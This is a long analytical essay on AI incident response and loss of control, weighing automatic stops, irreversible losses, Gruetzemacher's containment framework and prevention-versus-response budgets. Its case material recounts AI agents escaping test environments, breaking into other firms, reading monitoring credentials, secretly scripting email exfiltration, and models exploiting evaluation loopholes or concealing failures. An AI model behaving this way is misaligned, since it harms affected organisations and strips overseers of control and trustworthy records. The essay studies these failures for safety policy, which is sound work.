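Unlike OpenAI's kind of pause, a time limit doesn't need an alert to trigger it. If every run ended after 24 hours unless someone reviewed and renewed it, a failure that no monitor detected could last only a day before a person had to review the run. The reviewer might still renew it, as the on-call staff in effect did on 27 June.

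### Whether an automatic stop is still adaptation

An automatic stop does the same thing every time, using a trigger and a limit that its designers chose in advance, whereas adaptation fits the response to the event. The stop is therefore a product of hazard analysis, like the wall around the solvent tank, and should count in a safety case on the same terms. Engineers can test it hundreds of times and report how often it fails.

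However, it needs less foresight than most products of analysis. The exchange's programmers only had to decide that a price should not move so far so quickly, without anticipating that particular seller or how other computers would react to it. As Leveson's side of the argument holds, people could identify the hazardous state without being able to list its causes.

A resilience engineer can answer that the gaps in the analysis have merely moved into the choice of trigger. The flash crash fell short of the stock market's 20 per cent threshold, and most of Knight's trades did not trigger the pauses on individual shares. Both rules were sensible, but the people who wrote them had an earlier kind of failure in mind. Somebody still has to notice harm that no trigger covers and have the authority to stop the system by hand.

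People also have to adapt again once the system has stopped. They have to find out what happened, decide whether the stop has contained the failure and judge when to restart. In July the restart was the damaging step. OpenAI took the right service offline on 5 July but then resumed the evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing. A regulator could reasonably accept a tested automatic stop as the protection against a fast failure and ask for evidence of adaptive capacity only for the slower work that follows. That evidence would include who may authorise a restart and what they must know first.

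### What false alarms cost

The objection to automatic stops is that they will often halt work unnecessarily. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 evaluations a year, five of which go seriously wrong. Its monitor catches nine in ten of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 100 false alarms and four or five real ones, so about one alarm in 23 will be real.

If each needless stop costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, the false alarms cost about $2 million a year. The stops pay for themselves if each real incident they catch would have cost more than about $440,000. That threshold is low, since Wijk and colleagues estimate that their brief investigation alone used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models, not counting the work of the two companies and the outside security firm or the harm to Hugging Face.

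When people decide how to respond, a monitor whose alarms are false 22 times out of 23 will also lead them to expect the next alarm to be false. Nobody has established that this expectation influenced the advice given on 27 June. OpenAI's later rule guards against it by requiring staff to show that an alarm is false. An automatic stop removes the temptation to dismiss alarms, but only until managers who are tired of interruptions raise the threshold.

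Badly placed thresholds can also cause the problem they are meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause when a main share index moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Regulators dropped the scheme the next day. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the limit halted trading.

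Some false alarms cause harm directly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, an automatic system meant to prevent a dangerous state reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The design did not ensure that a mistaken activation would be safe.

Hugging Face met a milder version of this problem while responding to the July attack. It tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. It does not oppose such filters, but it advises others to have a suitable model ready before an incident. Responders should likewise use a drill to find out whether any automatic stop would also shut down the tools they need.

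## Judging AI failures that cannot be undone

A company can recover from stopping needlessly and usually from stopping too late. Some losses caused by AI cannot be reversed, however well people respond afterwards. The value of adaptive capacity therefore depends on how much of a loss people can reverse and how late they can still act.

### Four kinds of AI loss

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a faulty release. If an update to a medical chatbot starts recommending wrong doses, engineers can restore the previous version, and every user gets it at once. This prevents further harm from the update, but it does not help patients who have already taken a wrong dose.

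An organization can contain a data breach but cannot undo it. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) describes the usual response as finding out how far the intruder got, notifying the people affected and fixing the weakness. None of these steps retrieves the data, and some of it, such as a patient's diagnosis, cannot be replaced the way a password can.

A model's weights are the values it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Hugging Face platform hosted more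 than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety limits removed. The platform took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but taking a model down does not delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

A company that publishes its model's weights also loses much of its chance to notice early signs of misuse. Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could find these accounts partly because it runs Claude on a closed system. Theft can be just as hard to notice, because an attacker can approximate a model by sending it very large numbers of ordinary queries.

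An irreversible step is not always harmful. More than 70 companies argued in a July letter that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and Hugging Face relied on one to investigate the attack on its own systems. The harm from publishing a model depends on what the model can do. Unlike with theft, the company chooses when to publish, so it can first test how dangerous the model is with its safeguards removed.

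The most serious loss is a lasting loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A United Nations scientific panel sets a lower threshold. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, it counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July attack arguably met the panel's definition for some days, but it did not meet the report's stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control at a bearable cost. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called such events a significant loss of control. A safety case that mentions loss of control should state which definition it uses.

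| Loss | What people can do afterwards | What they cannot restore | When prevention has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | Withdraw it | The health or money that users lost in the meantime | Before release, though a quick withdrawal limits the harm |
| Data breach | Find its extent, warn people, change passwords | The secrecy of the data | Before anyone copies the data |
| Published or stolen weights | Protect likely targets, withhold the next model | Control over every copy | Before publication or theft |
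| Lasting loss of human control | Little or nothing, if recovery is impossible | The ability to correct later mistakes | While people can still stop the system |

### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks partly by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He calls a risk endurable if people can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it destroys or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

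Bostrom argues that people learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and dangerous animals by trial and error, but that existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors." He says people have to foresee new threats and accept the burden of preventing them, rather than wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb would not have been a safe way to find out whether this could happen, though physicists now know that it was impossible.

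Wildavsky's case for resilience relied on there being survivors who could learn from a failure. A hospital can learn from a patient's death, and an industry can learn from an accident that destroys one firm. After a global and terminal loss, no larger group remains to learn.

People therefore cannot learn to prevent existential disasters by suffering them, though they might learn from smaller failures. To rule out learning for some kind of AI failure, someone would have to show that the first such failure is final and that no survivable precursor comes before it.

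### Whether the first failure is final

Bostrom defines existential disasters as final. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises him for setting the bar "unnecessarily high", so that worldwide catastrophes with survivors fall into a lesser category. The criticism matters here because showing that a particular AI failure would be final takes an argument about that failure, not just Bostrom's definition.

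In an essay published by the technology think tank IEET, Steve Fuller objects that a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. If he is right, there would be survivors who could learn from it. But Bostrom also counts as existential a future in which human life continues with its potential permanently thwarted. People who can no longer switch off or correct the systems that govern them might work out what went wrong but be unable to use the knowledge.

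It is therefore reasonable to assume that a loss of control people cannot reverse would be final, but not that the other losses in the table would be. For example, a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, but it can still learn from the harm and withhold the next model.

### Whether a warning would come first

Studying smaller failures is one way to gain the foresight Bostrom asks for. He does not claim that existential disasters come without warning, and near misses with nuclear weapons have given warnings without a nuclear war.

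Small AI failures are common. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Publicity about the attack on Hugging Face may explain part of the rise, because people report more once they know what to look for. Many of the reported failures, such as a chatbot ignoring a request for a short answer, may also share no causal path with a lasting loss of control.

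Even when precursors are common, a warning may not come in time. If there are 100 precursors per accident and an organisation notices every one, the precursor formula still gives about a 1 in 100 chance that the accident comes before any of them. A factory might accept that risk, but it is high for a loss that nobody could correct.

### The 2026 incidents as warnings

In 2026, agents from at least three leading developers broke out of test environments. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the other cases alongside OpenAI's. Claude models reached the systems of three organisations between April and July because someone had misconfigured the test environment. In May, one of Google's Gemini models got onto the internet because of a similar mistake and entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords.

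These incidents began the way a worse one could, with a capable agent finding a gap in its surroundings and using it. But OpenAI's agents stopped once staff had found and ended every run. A lasting escape would have required several more failures, because the agents would have needed a way to keep people from removing them and computers that OpenAI could not switch off.

Experts can agree that an incident is a precursor and still disagree about which repair is enough. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, who has co-written a book on the extinction risk from AI and called the attack "a warning shot to not make them smarter". Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, wanted better containment in place before release, just as a car has seat belts before anyone drives it. A company that followed Timsah would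 repair its test environment and carry on, while one that followed Soares would stop training more capable models.

The best evidence that people learned is what OpenAI did. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives the attack as a reason to strengthen the company's monitoring and secure its research environments. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused again.

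During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Woods describes a similar practice at large web services.

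Others could learn from it too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

But the August measures were not enough, because the September escape came about a month after the company announced them. Most of the repairs dealt with how agents got out, and less is known about why they try. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. The company suspects that this came from training models to resist prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. If so, a safety measure helped to cause the incident. OpenAI can hardly be confident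 in a repair until it knows the cause.

OpenAI's assurances also leave room for doubt. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

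The incidents therefore worked as precursors for escapes from test environments, and OpenAI acted on them within weeks. They provide much less evidence about whether people would get a warning before a lasting loss of control, because all of this learning began with a visible failure.

### When a system might hide the signs

Filming the shuttle's tank did not make foam fall from it less often, but an AI system may behave differently when people are watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A more capable system with reason to avoid correction might conceal the small failures that people would otherwise learn from. In July the agents left enough records for investigators to reconstruct most of what they did, so this worry is mainly about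 later systems.

Concealment changes how to interpret a period without incidents. Suppose an assessor starts with the probabilities in the second column of this invented example, and a year passes without an incident.

| Possibility | Probability at the start | Chance of a quiet year if true | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| It is unsafe, and the signs are visible | 20% | 10% | 3% |
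| It is unsafe, and it conceals the signs | 10% | 90% | 12% |

The quiet year is good news overall, but it slightly raises the probability of concealment, which now accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining danger, up from a third. More quiet years would help very little. Safe and concealing systems produce the same record, so the probability that the system is safe cannot rise above 87.5 per cent, however many quiet years pass.

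Only another kind of evidence, such as outside records of network traffic or research into how the model works internally, can distinguish a system that has not failed from one that hides its failures. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly say of tampered models that testing can establish how a model behaves but not what it is. A safety case that relies on a clean record should explain why a system that hid its failures would have produced a different record.

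### Gruetzemacher's plan for losing control

Most work on AI safety tries to prevent a loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for what happens once prevention has failed. He adopts the definition in Bengio and colleagues' report, which covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. People need a response plan for the first kind, but no such plan can help with the second, so they have to act beforehand to prevent it.

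He then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. People lose control by accident when, for example, many AI systems interact faster than anyone can oversee them, or a society depends on AI too heavily to switch it off. The loss is adversarial when a system intentionally undermines human control.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers against accidents. They trigger automatically, separate systems that are interacting too fast, and allow a quick restart. One example is the pause in futures trading during the flash crash. He recommends escalation against an adversary, with people authorising increasingly severe measures and keeping each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He grades both by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

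| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI as a countermeasure |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinating between countries |
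| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

The July attack belongs in Class 0 because OpenAI could end it by stopping its own runs. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for these measures because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

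After containing a system, people have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or they will face the same threat again. OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale when it decided to resume evaluations on 7 July. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them.

His most distinctive proposal is to move cases from the impossible class to the extremely costly one, which he calls resilience. For example, engineers could build autonomous robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their permission. The check would be in the hardware, so no software could override it. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a computer. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people would not have to outwit a more intelligent system.

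Such limits, like an automatic stop, come from hazard analysis and are different from adaptive capacity. An assessor who sees "resilience" in a safety case based on Gruetzemacher's framework should judge them as products of hazard analysis.

Gruetzemacher also wants societies to be able to survive the containment measures themselves, for example with food reserves and backup power. This does resemble adaptive capacity, because leaders who know that a shutdown will not starve people are more likely to order one in time.

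### Failures that adapt to the response

Fires, storms and epidemics can move faster than the people who fight them, but an adversarial AI system might also study those people's methods. Drills are weaker evidence in that case, because 59 successes against a failure that always behaves the same way are little evidence of success against one that changes after each attempt. The system may also learn from every response what people can detect and how they act.

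A quiet period after containment is hard to interpret for the same reason. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies that restart when people relax the restrictions, or might persuade people to relax them. The surest protection would be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the networks and computers, but he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. He also discusses a proposal to have another AI hunt down the escaped system. That AI would probably need as much freedom as its target, so it would create a second hazard of the same kind.

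Responders can reduce their disadvantage against a system that adapts by not testing some of their measures where the system can observe them, and by requiring separate people to approve a restart. Neither step has been proven against an AI adversary. The more a failing system can adapt, the more its safety case has to depend on limits that hold whatever the system does.

### Weak points in the framework

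Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves out detection and verification. He maintains that response should still work when both are poor. That might be true of a permanent limit such as the robots' permission check, but people can't begin escalating against a system they haven't noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind.

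The omission matters most for the most severe measures. Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. People could therefore lack permission to act until it is too late to help.

Responders also have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, but he does not explain how they would tell. The July attack is hard to classify. OpenAI described it as an unintended by-product of agents trying to solve an evaluation, but those agents cooperated to break into another company. Responders who mistake an adversary for an accident may restart too soon, while those who make the opposite mistake mostly lose time and money. When the case is unclear, it would be sensible to stop as fast as for an accident and restart as cautiously as for an adversary.

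Gruetzemacher's threshold for action is also risky. He suggests that a class of containment becomes justified when the damage from an incident exceeds roughly what the containment would cause. This works if the damage builds up gradually, but a system could be close to escaping permanently before it has harmed anyone. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $10 billion, and there is a 5 per cent chance that waiting leads to a permanent loss worth at least $1 trillion. The expected loss from waiting is at least $50 billion, even though there has been no damage so far. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher compares the threat itself with the cost of the shutdown, which is the better test for every class.

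Gruetzemacher calls for "an exhaustive list of assumptions" that keep a loss of control from becoming impossible to reverse. Hollnagel's objection to complete lists applies fully here, and Gruetzemacher accepts that the work would have to be ongoing. An incomplete list is still useful, because a physical limit works whatever caused the loss of control. But a capable adversary may need only one open route, so an incomplete list cannot show that recovery will always remain possible.

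Gruetzemacher says this work is politically easier than slowing AI development, but admits that it is unclear which organisation could manage it and that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. He hopes that strong defences will deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but notes that a system that expects to be replaced might take large risks anyway. He also does not work out how countries would coordinate, although a system spread across several countries could keep running after a shutdown in any one of them.

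A developer can apply the framework to its own systems without waiting for governments. For each model, it can name the physical limit that would still let people stop it, and have outsiders test whether that limit works without the model's cooperation. A developer that cannot name such a limit has no basis for claiming that its staff could recover control.

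## Dividing resources between hazard analysis and incident response for frontier AI

Testing a physical limit takes money and staff time that a developer could have spent on monitoring, on-call engineers or drills. The developer therefore has to split a limited budget between hazard analysis, which makes failure less likely, and incident response, which limits the loss once a failure has begun. Barriers and automatic stops count here as spending on analysis, because engineers choose their triggers and limits in advance.

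### A model of the choice

Suppose a company has 10 units to spend, *x* on analysis and *y* on response. Its expected loss is the chance of a failure times the size of the loss. Assume that the chance is proportional to 1/(1 + *x*) and the size to 1/√(1 + *y*), so that:

*expected loss* ∝ 1/(1 + *x*) × 1/√(1 + *y*), where *x* + *y* = 10

The first unit spent on analysis halves the chance of failure, while halving the loss takes three units of response. Both have diminishing returns. If the company spends *x* units on analysis and *y* on response, a small extra amount spent on analysis lowers the expected loss by a fraction proportional to 1/(1 + *x*), and the same amount spent on response lowers it by a fraction proportional to 1/(2(1 + *y*)). At the best split these are equal, because otherwise the company could gain by moving money from one to the other. So 1 + *x* = 2(1 + *y*), and a budget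 of 10 units is best split into 7 for analysis and 3 for response.

Incident response cannot reduce every loss. If it cannot reduce half of the loss, as when an intruder has already copied patients' records, the size of the loss becomes proportional to ½ + ½/√(1 + *y*). The best split is then about 9 for hazard analysis and 1 for response. The table gives the expected loss for several splits, as a percentage of the expected loss if the company spent nothing.

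| Analysis and response | Response can reduce the whole loss | Response can reduce half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 9 and 1 | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| 7 and 3 | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 6.8% | 11.7% |
| 0 and 10 | 30.2% | 65.1% |

If response can reduce the whole loss, a company that spends anywhere from 5 to 9 of its 10 units on analysis and the rest on response comes within about 13 per cent of the best result, so it does not need to find the exact best split. Spending nothing on response is worse, and spending nothing on analysis is much worse. If response can reduce only half the loss, a company that spends 3 units on response does worse than one that spends none.

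The best division of the budget does not depend on the original chance of failure or the original size of the loss, because both cancel out of the calculation. A company facing a loss of $10 million and one facing a loss of $10 billion should divide their budgets in the same way if their spending is equally effective, although the second should have a larger budget. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to favour hazard analysis. The case for favouring it depends on how much of the loss response cannot reduce. If more than about 82 per cent would remain however much was spent on response, the whole budget should go to analysis.

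A company should decide how to divide resources between hazard analysis and incident response separately for each hazard. Engineers can withdraw a faulty release quickly, so response deserves a substantial share of the money for that hazard. But nearly all the money for model weight theft should go to prevention, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

The best use of the next unit may also differ from the best use of most of the budget. If a company has spent 9 units on analysis and nothing on response, a tenth unit of analysis would cut its expected loss by 9 per cent. The same unit spent on response would cut it by 29 per cent, or by 15 per cent if response could not affect half the loss. Analysis would be the better choice only if response could not affect about 69 per cent or more of the loss.

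Nobody has measured these curves for AI. If analysis had the same square-root returns as response, the best split would be 5 and 5. The model is useful for showing which facts people disagree about, but the 7 and 3 split is not a recommendation.

### What the model leaves out

Analysis makes response more effective. The Mercury launch team could keep people safe before it had a diagnosis because it already knew the rocket's hazards. An AI company that has mapped every service its agents can reach knows where to look when they escape. Suppose analysis also multiplies the loss by 1/(1 + *x*)^¼. The best split then moves from 7 for analysis and 3 for response to about 7.6 and 2.4.

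Studying incidents also improves hazard analysis. Besides the three break-ins through a badly configured test environment, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the permitted scope. If studying incidents multiplies the chance of the next failure by 1/(1 + *y*)^¼, the best split becomes about 5.9 and 4.1.

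These two effects oppose each other, and nobody knows which is larger. The second depends on investigators finding out what happened, so a company that spends its response money only on restoring systems will not benefit from it.

One company's incident response can also protect others. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter is a critic's account, but its dates come from Anthropic's own reply. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have helped Anthropic find failures that its own monitoring had missed.

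A company that counts only its own losses will undervalue this kind of help. Suppose half the loss from an escape falls on the developer, which cannot recover it, and half on other organisations, which a quick warning would protect. The best split for everyone together is still about 9 and 1, but a developer that considered only its own half would spend nothing on response.

### The case for putting resilience first

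Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that resilience should be the main strategy of AI policy. They draw on Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before deployment, and liability and resilience, which mostly deal with harm that happens anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to establish before deployment. Wildavsky also recommended resilience for dangers that are hard to predict.

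They sort the measures they want into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to make good policy, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government.
- Preparing for particular harms with early warning systems, defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
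- Spreading AI widely, including through open models, and having several regulators instead of one.

They think people who disagree about the future of AI should be able to agree on the first three. They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend that governments proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

In the essay, "resilience" covers much more than incident response, and some of it, such as research on AI risks, is close to hazard analysis. The proposal is also mainly about what governments and the rest of society should build, so it does not justify a company moving its own staff from testing models to responding to failures.

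Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the calculation above. They hold that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from. The original probability cancels out of the calculation, but the split still depends on how quickly analysis and response reduce the loss, and nobody has a sound basis for those rates either. Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

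Their optimism about catastrophic misalignment is more open to question. They argue that an organisation will give an AI system important powers only after it has behaved well in less critical work, and that a robot which broke the law on a simple errand would be immediately shut down and redesigned. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted them, during a test. OpenAI did shut them down and change its systems, but more than a week after the agents first obtained internal data. The episode supports the essay's prediction that companies will correct such behaviour, but weakens the assumption that companies control how much access a system has in the meantime.

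In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor defended their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is an abnormal technology because even its developers do not know what risks will emerge, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. They argue that restricting access relies on a single barrier, which will not hold for long because open models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They accept that restrictions may help in the short run, and say governments should use the months gained to prepare.

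Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders learned to use them first on their own systems. Companies also paid people to report flaws and got better at installing fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

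The precedent fits AI-assisted attacks on software, where defenders can repair the flaws they find, but it fits less well where no repair exists. For biological weapons, the essay relies on the steps an attacker must still take after getting information from an AI model, such as buying materials. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would work whatever the source of the information, but it would stop the attack before any harm occurs, so it is closer to the wall around the solvent tank than to incident response.

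Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on economic and strategic competition to argue that countries should make resilience and risk management core elements of their national AI strategies.

### The case for prevention, and for balance

People who put prevention first usually have irreversible losses in mind. Bostrom argues that nobody can learn from an existential disaster by suffering it, which implies that the share of the loss that response cannot reduce is close to 100 per cent. On that assumption, the model also favours prevention. But the same conclusion does not follow for the many AI failures from which people can recover, and a company that prepares for every failure as if it were irreversible will respond badly to the recoverable ones.

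*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues for balancing prevention, response and resilience even when humanity's survival is at stake. It divides the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive if it does. The paper covers extinction from any cause, not only AI.

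Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of starting, response then fails 20 per cent of the time, and resilience fails 5 per cent of the time. The chance of extinction is the product of these figures, 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.02 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the result, as the EA Forum's *Defense in depth* also explains, so improving a strong defence can be worth as much as improving a weak one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

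That conclusion depends on a further assumption about cost, since halving the 2 per cent might be far cheaper or far more expensive than halving the 20 per cent. Prevention also stops smaller disasters that would never have threatened everyone, a benefit the calculation omits.

The figure for each defence also has to be its chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. With AI, that could be much higher than its average chance of failing, because a system capable enough to get past its developer's precautions is also more likely to evade the people who respond. If response failed 80 per cent of the time against such a system, the chance of extinction in the example would be four times higher. OpenAI's July incident shows how response could fail, since the agents that escaped also read credentials for the company's monitoring tool. Money for response is better spent on measures that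 the system cannot reach, such as a power supply that people can cut by hand.

### The coordination gap

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention still deserves most of the effort against existential risk, but argues that the next unit of effort would do more good in coordinated response. In the model, both claims can be true for a company that has spent heavily on analysis and almost nothing on response.

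He expects failures because even very reliable prevention leaves gaps. If each of 100 risky evaluations has an independent 1 per cent chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is 63 per cent. He then points out that AI companies' safety policies include little about what to do after an escape. In the versions he reviewed, companies set thresholds at which they must strengthen their safeguards, named who decides, and promised to halt or withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards. But each company wrote its plan only for itself, and none of the policies covered how a cloud provider, a power company or a rival laboratory should react if a model copied itself out of its developer's systems.

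Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A company that prepares for a shared emergency pays for the preparation, while the benefits spread to everyone. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom later. He cites an experiment on climate cooperation in which people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, because each expected the others to hold back.

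Other fields have shared rules for reporting and classifying incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so countries do not have to agree on terms during one. AI is harder to fit into such schemes because its failures cross categories and develop quickly, and because there are no decades of shared practice in handling them.

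He proposes a public registry of responses. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. Companies that filed good plans might get easier access to public computing power, and they could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

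Such a plan might have helped trace the attack on Hugging Face sooner. Suppose one scenario had been "an AI agent of unknown origin is breaking into a company", and every large developer had promised to search its own records within a day of hearing about such a case. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to trace the attack to its own agents, so the promise could have saved about three days. Faster tracing would not have protected Hugging Face's data, which the agents had already taken.

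Mengesha recognises that companies might file detailed plans they cannot carry out, and that officials might treat the filing as sufficient preparation. The Nimrod safety case failed in a similar way. Mengesha's minimum version includes regular tabletop exercises, but participants in these only talk through what they would do. An assessor would also want the timed, unannounced drills that a bounded claim requires.

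He offers no measurements to support his claim about the return on additional effort. His evidence is that incident response has received little attention, which makes a high return likely but does not establish it. Spending on response could achieve little if companies cannot cooperate because they or their governments are rivals. He answers that coordination can start within one country or among a few willing companies and still reduce uncertainty among them. He also notes that broader proposals for helping society adapt to AI do not explain how to carry them out.

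### What two international reports found about response capacity

Two expert groups assessed response capacity in 2026, and both found it weak. In the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues call efforts to build resilience against AI harms "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI harms, so nobody can yet draw even a rough version of the response curve in the model.

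They also describe how a weak point in one service can undo preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. An AI company's response plan could fail in the same way if its staff and backup systems depend on the model the company has just switched off.

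Funding figures for AI resilience are hard to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to technical work on AI resilience and other causes. OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, and Anthropic committed $10 million to research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. Bengio and colleagues compare these sums with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and conclude that known spending on resilience is small. Judging by these descriptions, little of this money would pay for anyone to detect or contain a failing AI system.

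The other assessment is the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which was published in July and sets out research priorities. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition covered risk assessment, safe development and control. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area, because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. It reports gaps in how organisations put incident response into practice and recommends shared incident reporting, similar to the way aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data.

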